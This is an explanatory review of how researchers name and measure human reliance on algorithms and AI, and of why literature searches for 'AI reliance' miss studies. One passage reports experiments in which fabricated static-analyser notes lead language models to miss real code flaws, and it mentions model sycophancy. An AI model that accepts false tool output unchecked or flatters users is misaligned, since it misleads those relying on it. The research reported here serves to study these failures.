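Suppose a patient learns that a doctor and an algorithm are equally accurate, has never seen either make a mistake, and chooses the doctor. Niszczota and Kaszás's definition counts this as algorithm aversion, but Filiz and colleagues' does not. Another patient distrusts an algorithm that is better than the doctor, but uses it because the doctor is on holiday. This patient is averse by Ku's definition but not by any definition based on behaviour.

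Many of the quoted definitions don't make clear whether the algorithm has to be better. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), for example, write that people tend to trust humans more "even when" the algorithm predicts more accurately. This could mean that the term applies only in those cases, or that it applies generally and they are the most striking examples. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann also use "even when" to describe people's default preference for humans. Filiz and colleagues list them among the researchers who require a recognisably better algorithm, but note that the algorithm in Castelo's own experiment was not recognisably the most reliable option. A paper's definition may therefore not match the conditions in its experiment.

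The strict definition has the advantage of identifying a clear mistake, at least if money is all that matters. In Filiz and colleagues' experiment, participants played business owners who had to choose between an algorithm and human experts to provide a service. Depending on the scenario, the service was driving passengers, reading medical scans, assessing criminal case files, matching couples, choosing recipes or forecasting the weather. Participants knew that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the experts 60%. They earned €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the experts cost them 40 cents on average. More people rejected the algorithm when a failure could do serious harm, although the researchers had predicted that people would be more careful in those scenarios and therefore less averse.

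Filiz and colleagues count every choice of the human experts over the algorithm as aversion. But some participants may not have distrusted the algorithm but thought that a person should assess a criminal case, whatever the success rates. To apply a definition based on distrust, the researchers would have had to ask participants why they chose the experts. No participant would meet a definition that requires having seen the algorithm make errors, because none had seen it at work.

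In 2020, Berger and colleagues distinguished unwillingness to rely on an algorithm after experiencing its errors from a general resistance to judgment by algorithms. The 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues mainly concern the response to errors, while those by Logg and colleagues concern only whether people resist algorithms in general.

### What does "reliance" mean for an alarm?

"Reliance" has a narrower meaning in research on alarms. Joachim Meyer uses "compliance" for acting when an alarm sounds, and "reliance" for taking no action while it is silent because the person takes the silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

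Suppose an alarm in a control room sounds 50 times and the operator responds 40 times, for a compliance rate of 80%. During 100 periods of silence, the operator leaves the equipment alone in 70, for a reliance rate of 70%. An AI researcher who counted both alarms and silences as advice would report that the operator followed 110 of 150 pieces of advice, or 73%, and might call that figure reliance.

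The two kinds of response correspond to different errors. In the prescribing experiment, students who missed a harmful drug because the software gave no warning relied on it too much, in Meyer's sense. Students who left out a safe drug because of a false warning complied too much. AI researchers would usually call both errors overreliance.

The distinction is useful because compliance and reliance don't always change together. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007) compared automation that often missed problems with automation that often raised false alarms, while people also did a tracking task. Misses seemed to affect only reliance, but false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance. In a paper on alarms, "false alarms lowered reliance" means that people checked for themselves more often when the alarm was silent. A reader used to the AI literature could easily think it means that people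 rejected more warnings.

### Does the name of the machine matter?

Researchers also use different words to describe the machine to participants. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) lists ten such terms from earlier studies, including "automated system", "robot" and "sophisticated statistical model". Longoni and colleagues described medical AI in several ways within one paper, such as "a computer program" and "a well-trained algorithm". If people respond to the word itself, two experiments on the same kind of system could get different results just because of the wording.

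To test this, Langer and colleagues showed each of 397 people one of the ten terms and asked what they associated with it. The term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed, 36% in how tangible it seemed, and 18% in how capable it seemed. But when participants compared the system with a human on 13 tasks, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness, the term made no measurable difference. The researchers suggest that a direct comparison may lead people to think of any machine as "not a human". If so, the term may matter less in algorithm aversion experiments that ask people to choose between a human and a machine.

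In a second experiment, 622 people read about an employee whose work was assigned or evaluated by a human manager or by a system with one of six names. Overall, people trusted an "algorithm", a "robot" and a "sophisticated statistical model" more than "artificial intelligence". They also considered the algorithm and the statistical model fairer. But the term had no clear effect on a longer, seven-question measure of whether the procedure was just.

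This experiment repeated part of an earlier one by Lee, who had found no significant difference in trust between a manager and an "algorithm" when the task was assigning work. Langer and colleagues also found no significant difference when the system was called a "computer program" or a "robot", but people trusted it significantly less than the manager when it was described with any of the other four terms. They conclude that the choice of word could determine whether a replication succeeds.

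That may be true, but wording can't explain everything, because "algorithm" was Lee's own word and it was one of the four terms with a different result. Each combination of name and task had only about 44 participants, so one term can reach statistical significance and another can miss it even if the real difference between them is slight.

The experiment also measured trust and fairness in a written scenario where the system made the decision alone, so it can't show whether people would follow more advice from an "algorithm" than from an "AI". Some evidence suggests that descriptions affect behaviour too. Filiz and colleagues cite experiments by Hou and Jung in which the description of an algorithm changed how willing people were to follow its advice on estimation tasks.

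Researchers also use many names for the relationship between people and AI. Breckner, Neumayr and colleagues (2025), in *The Changing Nature of Human-AI Relations*, screened 803 records, included 658 and traced how the terms in them developed as research moved from interaction with AI towards collaboration with it. They warn that the variety may lead to jingle and jangle fallacies. Their review covers names for the overall relationship, not for following or rejecting advice, so it doesn't settle which of the terms in this field are equivalent. Counting terms and tracking which ones occur together also can't establish whether two researchers observed the same behaviour.

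### Automation bias in law and official reports

The EU's AI Act has made "automation bias" an official term for the tendency to rely automatically or too much on the output of a high-risk AI system. The Act requires human oversight of these systems, which include some used in hiring and in the courts. Under Article 14, providers must supply them in a way that enables the people overseeing them to stay aware of this possible tendency.

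The Act's description of over-reliance is broader than the original idea of letting an aid replace one's own search for information. A judge who studied a case thoroughly but still placed too much weight on a wrong prediction would be over-relying on it in the Act's sense. Article 14 has no matching term for relying too little, but it does require that overseers be able to disregard or override the system's output. An override is a safeguard there, while in research on drug alerts it is often a sign that something has gone wrong.

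The article *Automation bias in the AI Act* examines the legal consequences of bringing in a concept from outside the law. It argues that a duty to enable awareness of the bias will be hard to enforce, and that the Act focuses on providers and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes. A hospital that gives its radiologists 30 seconds per image may cause more automation bias than the company that made the software. Skitka's experiment on training also suggests that awareness prevents only some errors.

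The International AI Safety Report 2026, written for governments by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "automation bias" for a tendency to trust AI output without enough scrutiny, which makes it partly an attitude. The Act describes it as reliance, and psychologists originally used the term for a way of handling information. Someone who distrusts a system but copies its answers to save time would fit the Act's and the psychologists' descriptions better than the report's.

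### Can a language model have automation bias?

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) extended the term to cases where the tool's user is itself an AI. They studied language models that look for security flaws in code with the help of a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. They write that a model reading such a tool's output is in the position of the human user.

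The study used 916 pairs of functions, or short pieces of code, with a flaw in one version and a fix in the other. The models judged each function with different notes from the analyser, some of them fabricated. A false assurance stated that a safety check was present when it was missing, and a false alarm stated the reverse. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances reduced the share of real flaws that models detected by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models often looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

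The British screening readers in Taib and colleagues' study showed a similar asymmetry. The remedies for models also have something in common with those for people. Instructions did not reliably help the models, but one model's accuracy under false assurances rose by 12 percentage points when it verified each of the tool's claims separately and was then shown the refuted ones. A second model's gain was smaller and could have been due to chance.

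Similar behaviour doesn't prove a similar cause. Liu and Gao's experiment wasn't designed to test whether limited attention, or any other explanation for automation bias in people, applies to a language model. Calling the result automation bias is reasonable if the term refers to an error in using a tool's output, but assuming that the human explanations also apply because the name is the same would be a jingle fallacy.

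Computer scientists already had other names for similar behaviour. Those who research "knowledge conflicts" study what a model does when a document contradicts what the model has learned. Liu and Gao cite an experiment in which models adopted wrong information from a document over their own correct answer in more than 60% of cases, which in a person would be a switch to wrong advice. "Sycophancy", the tendency of a model to agree with its user, is also closely related, but the pressure comes from a person's opinion rather than a tool's report.

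### Why keep separate names?

Replacing all these overlapping terms with "overreliance" and "underreliance" could lose useful distinctions. Hartman warns of this risk in efforts to remove redundant names. Wulff and Mata similarly point out that constructs that sound alike can still differ, such as a person's feeling of stress and the level of the stress hormone cortisol in their body.

Selective adherence is an example of a distinction that could get lost. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc proposed the term for a tendency to follow algorithmic advice when it matches one's existing stereotypes or beliefs. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach report that they found no general automation bias in their study, but that participants were more likely to follow an algorithm's negative assessment if it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

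An average can hide this unequal treatment. Suppose an official follows 80% of an algorithm's negative assessments of minority applicants and 40% of those of everyone else. With equal numbers in each group, the official follows 60% overall, which could look like moderate and sensible use of the advice. Lowering both rates by 20 percentage points would reduce reliance but leave the unequal treatment in place.

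Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's own experiment shows why the difference matters for oversight. Some participants received scores from a hiring algorithm that was biased against certain applicants. Participants changed the biased scores more often than the unbiased ones, so they did not follow the algorithm blindly. Yet about 60% of those who saw the biased scores said they had not noticed the bias, and people with more negative attitudes towards the applicants were less likely to notice it. This last finding is a correlation, but it suggests that the people who most need to correct such an algorithm may be the least likely to do so.

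Other names mark differences in what people know or do. A sales planner may change a forecast because of an upcoming promotion that is missing from the software's data. Participants in the 2015 aversion experiments had no such extra information. A customer who refuses an AI service never receives its advice, while a doctor with alert fatigue has received so many warnings that they no longer attract attention. Better evidence of accuracy might persuade the customer, but the doctor probably needs fewer false alarms.

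Two constructs can also differ in time scale. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* distinguishes overreliance, a failure of judgment in a particular case, from overdependence, a lasting pattern of letting AI replace one's own judgment and learning. Each can occur without the other. For example, someone could use AI for every calculation for years, never accept a wrong answer, and still lose the ability to calculate unaided.

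These differences justify a separate name only if they affect what people do or what helps them. Wulff and Mata propose using language models to compare the wording of definitions and questionnaires, which can quickly reveal likely duplicates. They cite an analysis that produced a set of personality measures with 75% fewer constructs. But the method works best on text, and much of the evidence on reliance consists of switches, overrides and missed warnings. Two papers may also define their terms almost identically but give people tasks that require different skills. A stronger test would measure, say, alert overrides and advice discounting in the same doctors. It would check whether doctors who do more of one also do more of the other, and whether reducing false alarms changes both.

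## Why does a search for AI reliance miss relevant studies?

Reviewers usually look for studies in a literature database such as Scopus, which covers journals and conferences in most academic fields. For each publication, the database stores a record with the title, the abstract (a short summary), the authors' keywords and details such as the date. Most searches check only the title, abstract and keywords for the reviewer's words. If the word "reliance" appears only in the main body of a study, such a search won't find it.

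### How a search string works

A search string combines a reviewer's search terms with AND and OR. OR widens a search, so "AI OR machine learning" finds every record that contains either term. AND narrows it, so "AI AND reliance" finds only records that contain both. Reviewers typically list alternative words for each part of their topic, join the words in each list with OR, and join the lists with AND.

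A search for "AI AND reliance" returns only studies that match both terms. It would miss an abstract that reads "Radiologists over-relied on an AI system", because "over-relied" does not match "reliance". It would also miss "Nurses' reliance on an automated alarm", because that abstract has no AI word.

Two measures describe how well a search works. Recall is the share of all relevant studies that the search finds, and precision is the share of the studies found that are relevant:

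recall = relevant studies found / all relevant studies

precision = relevant studies found / all studies found.

Joining lists of search terms with AND can reduce recall more than a reviewer might expect. Suppose there are 100 relevant studies, of which 80 have an AI word in their records and 60 have a reliance word. The search can find at most 60 of them, and it will find only 40 if the 20 studies without an AI word all have a reliance word. If the two kinds of word occur independently, the search will find about 48, so it will miss about half the studies even though each list alone would find most of them.

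Adding alternative terms to a search list can raise recall and never lowers it, but it usually reduces precision, and someone has to read the extra titles and abstracts.

A reviewer can easily calculate precision after reading the results, but recall is harder because nobody has a list of the studies that the search missed. Snowballing provides a partial check. The reviewer takes the relevant studies already found and looks through the works they cite (a backward search) and the later works that cite them (a forward search). Any new relevant study shows that the original search was incomplete.

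### How often do people choose the same word?

People who name the same thing independently often choose different words. *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) studied the words people spontaneously chose in five areas related to computer applications. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20.

If people chose equally often among five names, two of them would agree with probability 5 × (1/5)² = 0.20. Some names are more popular than others, but a 0.20 probability of agreement also limits how popular the best one can be. If a share *p* of people favour a name, two people will both choose it with probability *p*². This can't exceed the total probability of agreement, 0.20, so *p* can't be more than about 0.45, and even the most popular name would fail for more than half of the people. In simulations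 by Furnas and colleagues, a system that recognised only its designer's favourite word failed 80–90% of the time in many common situations.

People who study reliance on machines have used at least nine sets of terms, so a reviewer who needs studies from several fields can miss some by searching with the usual terms of one. Abstracts contain many words, and a search string can list several alternatives, which makes a match more likely. But the terms researchers learn in their own field may not include those used in others.

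### A search that found 45 of 71 studies

The survey by Eckhardt and colleagues is a good test case because they published their search in detail. They joined two lists of terms with AND. The first list had "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "deep learning" and their abbreviations. The second had "reliance", "overreliance" and "underreliance".

They used this string to search titles, abstracts and authors' keywords in four databases, for articles published up to the end of 2023. Three of them, the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore and AISeL, specialise in computing, engineering or information systems. They included the fourth, Scopus, for its broader coverage.

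The search returned 1,337 records, of which 45 were relevant, a precision of 3.4%. Many of the others used "reliance" to describe an AI system's dependence on labelled data or similar resources. Searching for the word also misses relevant studies of human behaviour.

Eckhardt and colleagues then looked through the works that the 45 studies cited and the works that cited those studies. After removing duplicates and ineligible articles, they screened 1,465 and found 26 more relevant studies, for a total of 71.

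So the original search had found 45 of the 71 known studies, or 63%. This is an upper limit on its recall, because snowballing may also have missed relevant studies. If it missed 20, for example, recall would be 45/91, or 49%.

The paper gives two main reasons for the 26 misses. Several articles had appeared in outlets excluded from the Scopus search, which was limited to the top 25% of outlets by citation score in certain subject categories to keep the number of results manageable. Snowballing was expected to recover anything important. Some of the 26 articles also discussed reliance only in the main text, not in the title, abstract or keywords.

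The paper doesn't report how many of the 26 missed articles each reason explains, so the 37% shortfall can't all be attributed to vocabulary. If the outlet filter alone accounted for 13 of the 26, the same search words would have found 58 of the 71 studies, or 82%, without the filter.

Differences between the database searches, which are listed in the appendix, may be another cause. The strings for the ACM Digital Library and IEEE Xplore include all six AI terms, but the one for Scopus has only "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". A psychology paper on "reliance on machine learning" could therefore match the survey's general string but not the Scopus string, even though Scopus is the database most likely to contain it. The AISeL search covered titles and abstracts but not keywords.

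### Why the survey left out related terms

The string omits "rely" and "relies" because, Eckhardt and colleagues explain, these words would have returned many irrelevant results. This is plausible, since an abstract on almost any technical subject may say that a method "relies on" something. But the omission makes the selection partly arbitrary. An abstract that mentions "over-reliance" matches, because the database treats the second half of the hyphenated word as "reliance", while one reporting that people "over-rely" on AI does not match unless it also uses the noun.

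They also left out terms such as "trusting behavior". They wanted to learn how researchers define and use the concept of reliance, and thought that researchers often choose other terms to emphasise something different, such as an attitude or an intention.

This is a good reason if the question is how researchers use the word, because a paper that never uses it can't help answer that. It is less convincing for other questions the survey addresses, such as whom researchers recruit for experiments and how they measure people's responses to advice. A study can help answer those even if it uses a different word for the behaviour.

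Studies can also cover the same subject in different words. Raees and Papangelis's review of appropriate reliance lists a 2020 study by Yang and colleagues among those that measured overreliance and underreliance, although its title refers to "appropriate trust in machine learning", which suggests a study of attitudes. The study falls within the survey's dates and appeared at a conference that the ACM Digital Library covers, but it isn't among the survey's 71 studies, most likely because the word "reliance" is missing.

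The studies selected for the survey also weaken the argument for leaving out other search terms. At least seven of the 71 have "algorithm aversion", "algorithm appreciation" or "automation bias" in their titles. They include the 2018 journal version of the experiments on adjustable forecasts by Dietvorst and colleagues, and the 2019 papers by Logg and colleagues and by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann. The survey includes these as studies of AI reliance, although its search string contained no term designed to find research on algorithm aversion.

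### Testing the string on well-known papers

Applying the search string by hand to the titles of well-known papers shows which half of it misses relevant studies. Most of the papers in the table appeared in earlier sections. The table also includes two others for comparison. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) studied whether people rely more on algorithms or on other people as a counting task gets harder. Keding and Meissner (2021) studied how managers use AI advice in decisions about research investment.

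| Paper | Wording in the title | AI half | Reliance half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and Riley (1997) | "automation", "misuse", "disuse" | Fails | Fails |
| Skitka and colleagues (1999) | "automation bias" | Fails | Fails |
| Lee and See (2004) | "automation", "appropriate reliance" | Fails | Passes |
| Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) | "complacency", "automation" | Fails | Fails |
| Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) | "algorithm aversion" | Fails | Fails |
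| Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) | "algorithm aversion", "imperfect algorithms" | Fails | Fails |
| Logg and colleagues (2019) | "algorithm appreciation" | Fails | Fails |
| Castelo and colleagues (2019) | "algorithm aversion" | Fails | Fails |
| Bogert and colleagues (2021) | "rely", "algorithms" | Fails | Fails |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) | "Human–AI", "automation bias" | Passes | Fails |
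| Keding and Meissner (2021) | "overreliance", "AI-augmented" | Passes | Passes |

Only the last title matches both halves of the search. The title by Bogert and colleagues describes AI reliance about as directly as a title can, but it uses "rely" instead of "reliance" and "algorithms" instead of "AI". Lee and See's title includes "appropriate reliance" but doesn't match because it uses "automation" instead of "AI".

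The search tends to miss older and newer papers for different reasons. In the older papers, the machine is a cockpit computer or a statistical model, which few people at the time would have called AI, so the papers don't match the "AI" half of the search string. Newer papers are more likely to mention AI, but those that describe their subject as automation bias or algorithm aversion may not use the word "reliance".

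The search may still find a paper whose title lacks the necessary words, because they may appear in the abstract or keywords. Only about two dozen of the survey's 71 titles include "reliance" or "overreliance", so many of the 45 studies in the original search must have matched in some other part of the record. But if a title has no word from either search list, the search can find the paper only if its short abstract or few keywords happen to include a word from each.

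Some papers would be missed even if the search covered abstracts and keywords. The radiologist study by Agarwal and colleagues has "Artificial Intelligence" in its title, but "reliance" doesn't appear in its title, abstract or keywords, so no change to the AI half of the search string would find it. The study came out in 2026, too late for this survey, but a reviewer who ran the same string today would still miss it.

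### How did the aversion studies get in?

The survey's appendix lists the search string and filters for each database but not which step found which study. The titles of the papers by Dietvorst, Logg and Castelo and their colleagues contain no term from either half of the string, so the survey found each paper either through its abstract or keywords, or through citations. Citations seem more likely, because a database search would have found a paper only if its abstract or keywords contained terms from both halves.

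The absence of the original 2015 paper on algorithm aversion is more puzzling. Eckhardt and colleagues accepted peer-reviewed articles published after 2010, so its date didn't rule it out. But the oldest study in their set is from 2018, and their reference list doesn't include the 2015 paper.

The search string could easily have missed the 2015 paper, since the title matches neither half of the string. Snowballing would then have found it only if at least one of the first 45 studies cited it. The 2018 paper by the same researchers builds directly on the 2015 experiments. If it was among the 45, checking its references would have added the 2015 paper to the screening list. But if the 2018 paper was itself found through snowballing, its references may never have been checked, because the survey describes only one round.

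Even then, it would be surprising if none of the 45 studies cited such a well-known paper. The survey may have excluded it, perhaps because its forecasts came from a statistical model that didn't count as AI. But the 2018 experiments also used a statistical model. The paper may also have been overlooked, since there were more than a thousand articles to screen. The survey gives no reason for the paper's absence, so the absence isn't clear evidence that the search string failed.

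### A search in which snowballing found nothing

Raees and Papangelis reviewed a narrower subject, experiments that measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. They first searched the ACM Digital Library for "human-AI reliance" and "human-AI decision-making", then skimmed the results to choose their final keywords. These were "appropriate reliance", "over-reliance" and "under-reliance", combined with "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "human-AI decision-making".

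Taking new search terms from the articles an initial search finds is a sensible way to learn a field's usual vocabulary, but it is partly circular. Articles found by searching for "reliance" will yield more terms containing "reliance" and are less likely to yield "advice discounting" or "alert override".

Raees and Papangelis searched Scopus in mid-2025 and the ACM Digital Library in December 2025 for work from 2018 onwards. They selected 22 of the 729 results, a precision of 3.0%. They found no more studies that met their criteria when they checked the relevant references of those 22 or when they tried IEEE Xplore and Google Scholar.

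By the reasoning used for Eckhardt's survey, the upper limit on recall here is 22/22, or 100%, which rules nothing out. The search may have found every relevant study, or it may have missed some that snowballing couldn't reach.

The second possibility is realistic because the reviewers checked only the references of the 22 studies, and a reference list contains almost nothing newer than the paper itself. Twenty of the 22 studies date from 2023 or later, so most of the works they cite were published before this research became common. To find newer studies, the reviewers would also have needed to check which papers cite the 22.

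In their background section, Raees and Papangelis discuss automation bias and algorithm aversion as causes of relying on AI too much or too little, and cite the 2015 aversion paper and Romeo and Conti's review of automation bias. But neither term is among their search keywords. They do acknowledge that they may have missed studies that use "appropriate trust" to mean appropriate reliance.

Adding the two terms might not have produced many more studies, because the reviewers required objective measures of appropriate reliance. They rejected studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or switches to its advice. The 2015 aversion experiments would have failed this requirement because participants chose between two forecasters for a whole series of predictions, and they would also have been too old. A newer study of automation bias that counted how often people accepted wrong advice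 could have qualified, but the keywords would have found it only if it also used a suitable reliance term.

Another review also gained little from snowballing. *For Those About to Rely* (Schaschek, Spatscheck and Winkelmann, 2024) classified experiments on AI reliance. It narrowed 5,721 results from four databases to 172 and then to 53 studies. Forward and backward citation searches brought the total to 55. The original search had therefore found 96% of the final studies, compared with 63% for Eckhardt and colleagues.

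The 55 studies that Schaschek and colleagues selected include several with "automation bias" or "algorithm aversion" in the title, so their search found at least some research under other names. But the selection omits the 2018 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues and the 2019 papers by Logg and colleagues and by Castelo and colleagues, all of which Eckhardt and colleagues counted as studies of AI reliance. And more than half of the 55 studies don't appear in Eckhardt and colleagues' reference list.

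The two reviews had different inclusion rules, which must explain some of the mismatch. Schaschek and colleagues looked for studies of people making decisions with AI and didn't require a particular measure of reliance. Still, both teams tried to collect experiments on AI reliance up to roughly the same date, and their collections were largely different. The 96% figure therefore shows only that snowballing added little to the search, and doesn't measure how many studies both steps missed.

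### Why citations can stay within one field

Snowballing, or following citations from paper to paper, is meant to compensate for missing search terms, because the reviewer doesn't need to know which term the next paper uses. But it works only if papers that use different terms cite each other. Researchers tend to cite what they have read, which depends on the journals they follow and the terms they search for. A computer scientist who searches for "overreliance" will mostly find and cite other papers on overreliance, so a reviewer who follows those citations will mostly find papers that use the same term.

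The studies a search finds also depend on its starting set. More than half of the 71 studies in Eckhardt's survey came from five outlets, all in human-computer interaction and information systems. The survey takes this as a sign that research on AI reliance is concentrated in human-computer interaction. That may be true, but three of the four databases it searched specialise in computing and neighbouring subjects, and the snowballing started from studies found in those databases.

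Studies in one field do cite work from another, but they often cite the same few famous papers. Suppose a reviewer starts with 40 studies of overreliance, and there are 50 relevant studies of algorithm aversion. If 30 of the 40 cite the 2015 aversion paper and none cites any other aversion study, a backward search through their reference lists will find that one paper 30 times and miss the other 49. To find those, the reviewer would have to do a second round of searching, through the works that cite the 2015 paper.

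Forward searches have a different weakness. They find fewer articles when the starting papers are recent, because many of the papers that will eventually cite them have not yet been published. Of the 71 studies, 49 were published in 2022 or 2023. Eckhardt and colleagues searched for articles citing the first 45 and found 441, or about ten per study.

### Which misses are due to wording?

A review can leave out relevant studies for reasons unrelated to the terms they use, and better search terms would not fix those omissions.

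| Reason for absence | Example | Would more search words help? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A title with "rely on algorithms" in place of "reliance on AI" | Yes |
| Database or outlet | Eckhardt's Scopus search excluded all but the top 25% of outlets | No |
| Date | Raees and Papangelis started in 2018, three years after the first aversion experiments | No |
| Inclusion rule | Raees and Papangelis rejected studies that measured only agreement or switching | No |
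| Screening | The reviewers see a study and reject or overlook it | No |

Eckhardt and colleagues' outlet filter used Scopus subject categories that included computer science, business and psychology, but not medicine. Their search could therefore have missed an experiment in a radiology journal even if its title had been "Overreliance on AI". They did the snowballing without the filter, so it could still have found such a study, but only if the study was linked through citations to one of the first 45.

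Screening can also remove a study that the search terms found. Brachman and colleagues (2022) studied how people and AI resolve disagreements when labelling data. The paper's title contains both "Reliance" and "Human-AI", and it appeared in an ACM journal, so the search string should have returned it. Schaschek and colleagues selected this study, but it isn't among the 71 in Eckhardt's survey. Eckhardt's team either decided that it didn't fit or overlooked it.

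Date limits can exclude both older and newer studies. Eckhardt and colleagues published their survey in *ACM Computing Surveys* in November 2025, but their search stopped at the end of 2023, so the survey was already missing almost two years of a fast-growing literature. Anyone who uses it today has to search separately for newer studies, whatever terms those studies use.

Reviewers leave out some of these studies deliberately. A reviewer who wants to know how people respond to modern AI may reasonably exclude cockpit experiments from the 1990s, and these don't count as misses because recall is relative to the review's question. A study's wording, however, has no necessary connection to that question, and nobody would deliberately exclude an experiment because its abstract uses "over-rely" instead of "over-reliance".

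The causes also overlap, so it is hard to tell how many studies a better search string would recover. The title of the 1999 flight-simulation experiment by Skitka and colleagues matches neither half of Eckhardt's string, and the study is also too old for the survey. If "automation bias" were added to the string, the title would match, but the date filter would still exclude the study. To measure the effect of wording alone, a reviewer has to count only the studies that meet every other condition but don't match the string. Eckhardt and colleagues could do this for the 26 studies they discovered late by checking which ones appeared in outlets that their original search covered.

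## How do missed studies change a review's conclusions?

Reviewers can miss half the relevant studies and still reach the right conclusion, provided the studies they find resemble the ones they miss. They are more likely to go wrong if the missed studies differ in their participants, tasks or results. Reviewers can check for this by comparing reviews of similar behaviour that used different search terms.

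### How much do the reviews overlap?

Two reviews started from algorithm aversion. Burton and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making*, traced the idea across disciplines back to 1950. Mahmud, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *What influences algorithmic decision-making?*, searched seven databases, then followed citations.

Two other reviews started from automation bias. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, compared research in health care with research in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. Romeo and Conti reviewed only work with AI. Eckhardt and colleagues' survey started from the word "reliance".

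| Review | Subject or search words | Period | Studies and participants | Main conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burton and colleagues | Algorithm aversion | 1950–2018 | 61 articles | The causes fall into five connected themes, and researchers need to combine their theories |
| Mahmud and colleagues | Algorithm aversion | Up to about 2022 | 80 empirical studies | Researchers have studied the algorithm and the individual extensively, but the task very little |
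| Lyell and Coiera | Automation bias | 1983–2015 | 40 studies, six of them in health care | Automation bias also occurs when people do only one task |
| Romeo and Conti | "Professional", with a term such as "automation bias" or "over-reliance" and a term for working with AI | 2015 to April 2025 | 35 experiments with 19,774 people | Trust and task complexity increase automation bias, and professional experience reduces it |
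| Eckhardt and colleagues | "Reliance", "overreliance" or "underreliance", with a term for AI | 2010–2023 | 71 studies, 47 of them with crowdworkers | Research began around 2021 and neglects the characteristics of users and tasks |

The studies' dates rule out most overlap between the reviews. Burton's review stops in 2018, and Eckhardt's survey contains only one study from that year and none earlier, so they can share at most one study. Lyell and Coiera's 40 studies all predate 2018, so none can be among Eckhardt's 71 or Romeo and Conti's 35, the oldest of which is also from 2018.

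Twenty of the experiments in Romeo and Conti's review had appeared by the end of 2023, when Eckhardt's search stopped, but Eckhardt's survey includes only seven of them.

Wording probably explains part of the difference. None of the 13 missing studies has "reliance" or "overreliance" in its title, while three of the seven shared studies do. Six of the 13 were published in medical journals, and Eckhardt's Scopus search probably excluded some of those journals.

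The missing studies also had different participants. At least seven of the 13 tested professionals, such as radiologists, psychiatrists and police officers, in their own field. Only one of the seven shared studies clearly did so, with 150 senior executives.

Romeo and Conti also missed studies, including 64 of Eckhardt's 71 studies, partly because they excluded conference papers, a major form of publication in computer science. They acknowledge that their query "lacked sensitivity" and missed several relevant studies because of gaps in indexing and differences in terminology. They added other studies from reference lists and their own files.

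### A conclusion that changed across fields

Lyell and Coiera's review shows how looking beyond one field can change a review's conclusions. They report that the prevailing view in human factors was that automation bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once, as when a pilot flies the plane while monitoring the gauges. Hospital managers who accepted this view might think that a radiologist who reads one image at a time is not at risk.

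The reviewers searched nine databases covering medicine, engineering, psychology and business, and selected 40 of 890 papers. For each task, they noted whether people were also doing something else and rated how hard it was to verify the automation's output. They found automation bias even when people were doing only one task, typically when they were making a diagnosis rather than monitoring a system, and when the output was hard to verify.

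One sound counterexample was enough to refute the older view that automation bias occurs only when people multitask. Multitasking could still make the bias more likely. Lyell and Coiera's own explanation, that the bias depends on how much mental effort a decision takes, is less secure than their counterexamples because it rests on comparisons between different experiments, few of which reported a statistical test of automation bias against a control condition.

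### Did research on AI reliance begin around 2021?

Eckhardt and colleagues found eight studies from 2018 to 2020, then 14 from 2021, 18 from 2022 and 31 from 2023. They write that this increase suggests research on AI reliance began around 2021.

The other reviews show that researchers had been studying for decades how people follow and reject machine advice. All the studies Lyell and Coiera reviewed had appeared by 2015, and all those Burton reviewed had appeared by 2018. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) had already reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias.

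Eckhardt and colleagues separate AI from automation by AI's ability to predict, so they might reply that this older work isn't about AI. That is a fair reason to leave out studies of cockpit alarms, but a weaker reason to leave out studies of statistical models, which also predict. They include the 2018 paper on adjustable forecasts, which used such a model, and they acknowledge that the line between automation and AI is blurring.

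The number of studies a search finds per year can also rise because researchers change their vocabulary. Suppose they publish 20 relevant studies every year, but the share that use the word "reliance" rises from 10% to 80%. A search for that word would find two studies from the first year and 16 from the last.

Vocabulary probably doesn't explain all of the growth, because Romeo and Conti found a similar pattern with different search words and mostly different studies. Only two of the 35 experiments they reviewed appeared before 2021, compared with ten in 2023 and ten in 2024. So research on how people respond to modern AI probably did grow quickly after 2021, but research on the behaviour itself is much older.

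### Have researchers neglected expertise?

Eckhardt and colleagues found three studies of how expertise affects reliance on AI, and only nine of the 71 studies they reviewed recruited experts in the relevant field. They concluded that researchers neglect users' characteristics and called for more studies with true experts.

The reviews of algorithm aversion give a different impression. Mahmud and colleagues concluded that researchers had investigated individual factors "extensively", but those factors can include many things besides expertise. Burton and colleagues made "expectations and expertise" one of their five themes, although a theme may rest on only a few studies.

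Romeo and Conti's list is a better test. It includes 13 studies missing from Eckhardt's survey, and at least four of them compared people with more and less expertise. Bond et al. compared cardiology fellows with other physicians, Gaube et al. compared radiologists with other physicians, Nourani et al. compared experts with novices, and Dratsch et al. compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. Adding these four raises the number of such studies from Eckhardt's three to seven, or to six if the automated diagnoses in Bond's study don't count as AI.

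Studies that recruit experts are also more common than Eckhardt's survey suggests. *Effectiveness of AI-based decision support systems in work environment* (Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield, 2024) reviews 44 articles published since 2018 that tested such systems on experts in controlled experiments. Only nine of the studies in Eckhardt's survey recruited experts, so roughly 35 or more of the 44 must be missing from it. Some may be too recent, and others may not have measured reliance.

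Missed studies could still change the findings of Eckhardt's survey on who takes part in this research. Crowdworkers were the participants in 47 of the survey's 71 studies (66%). Adding 24 studies with other participants would bring that share below half.

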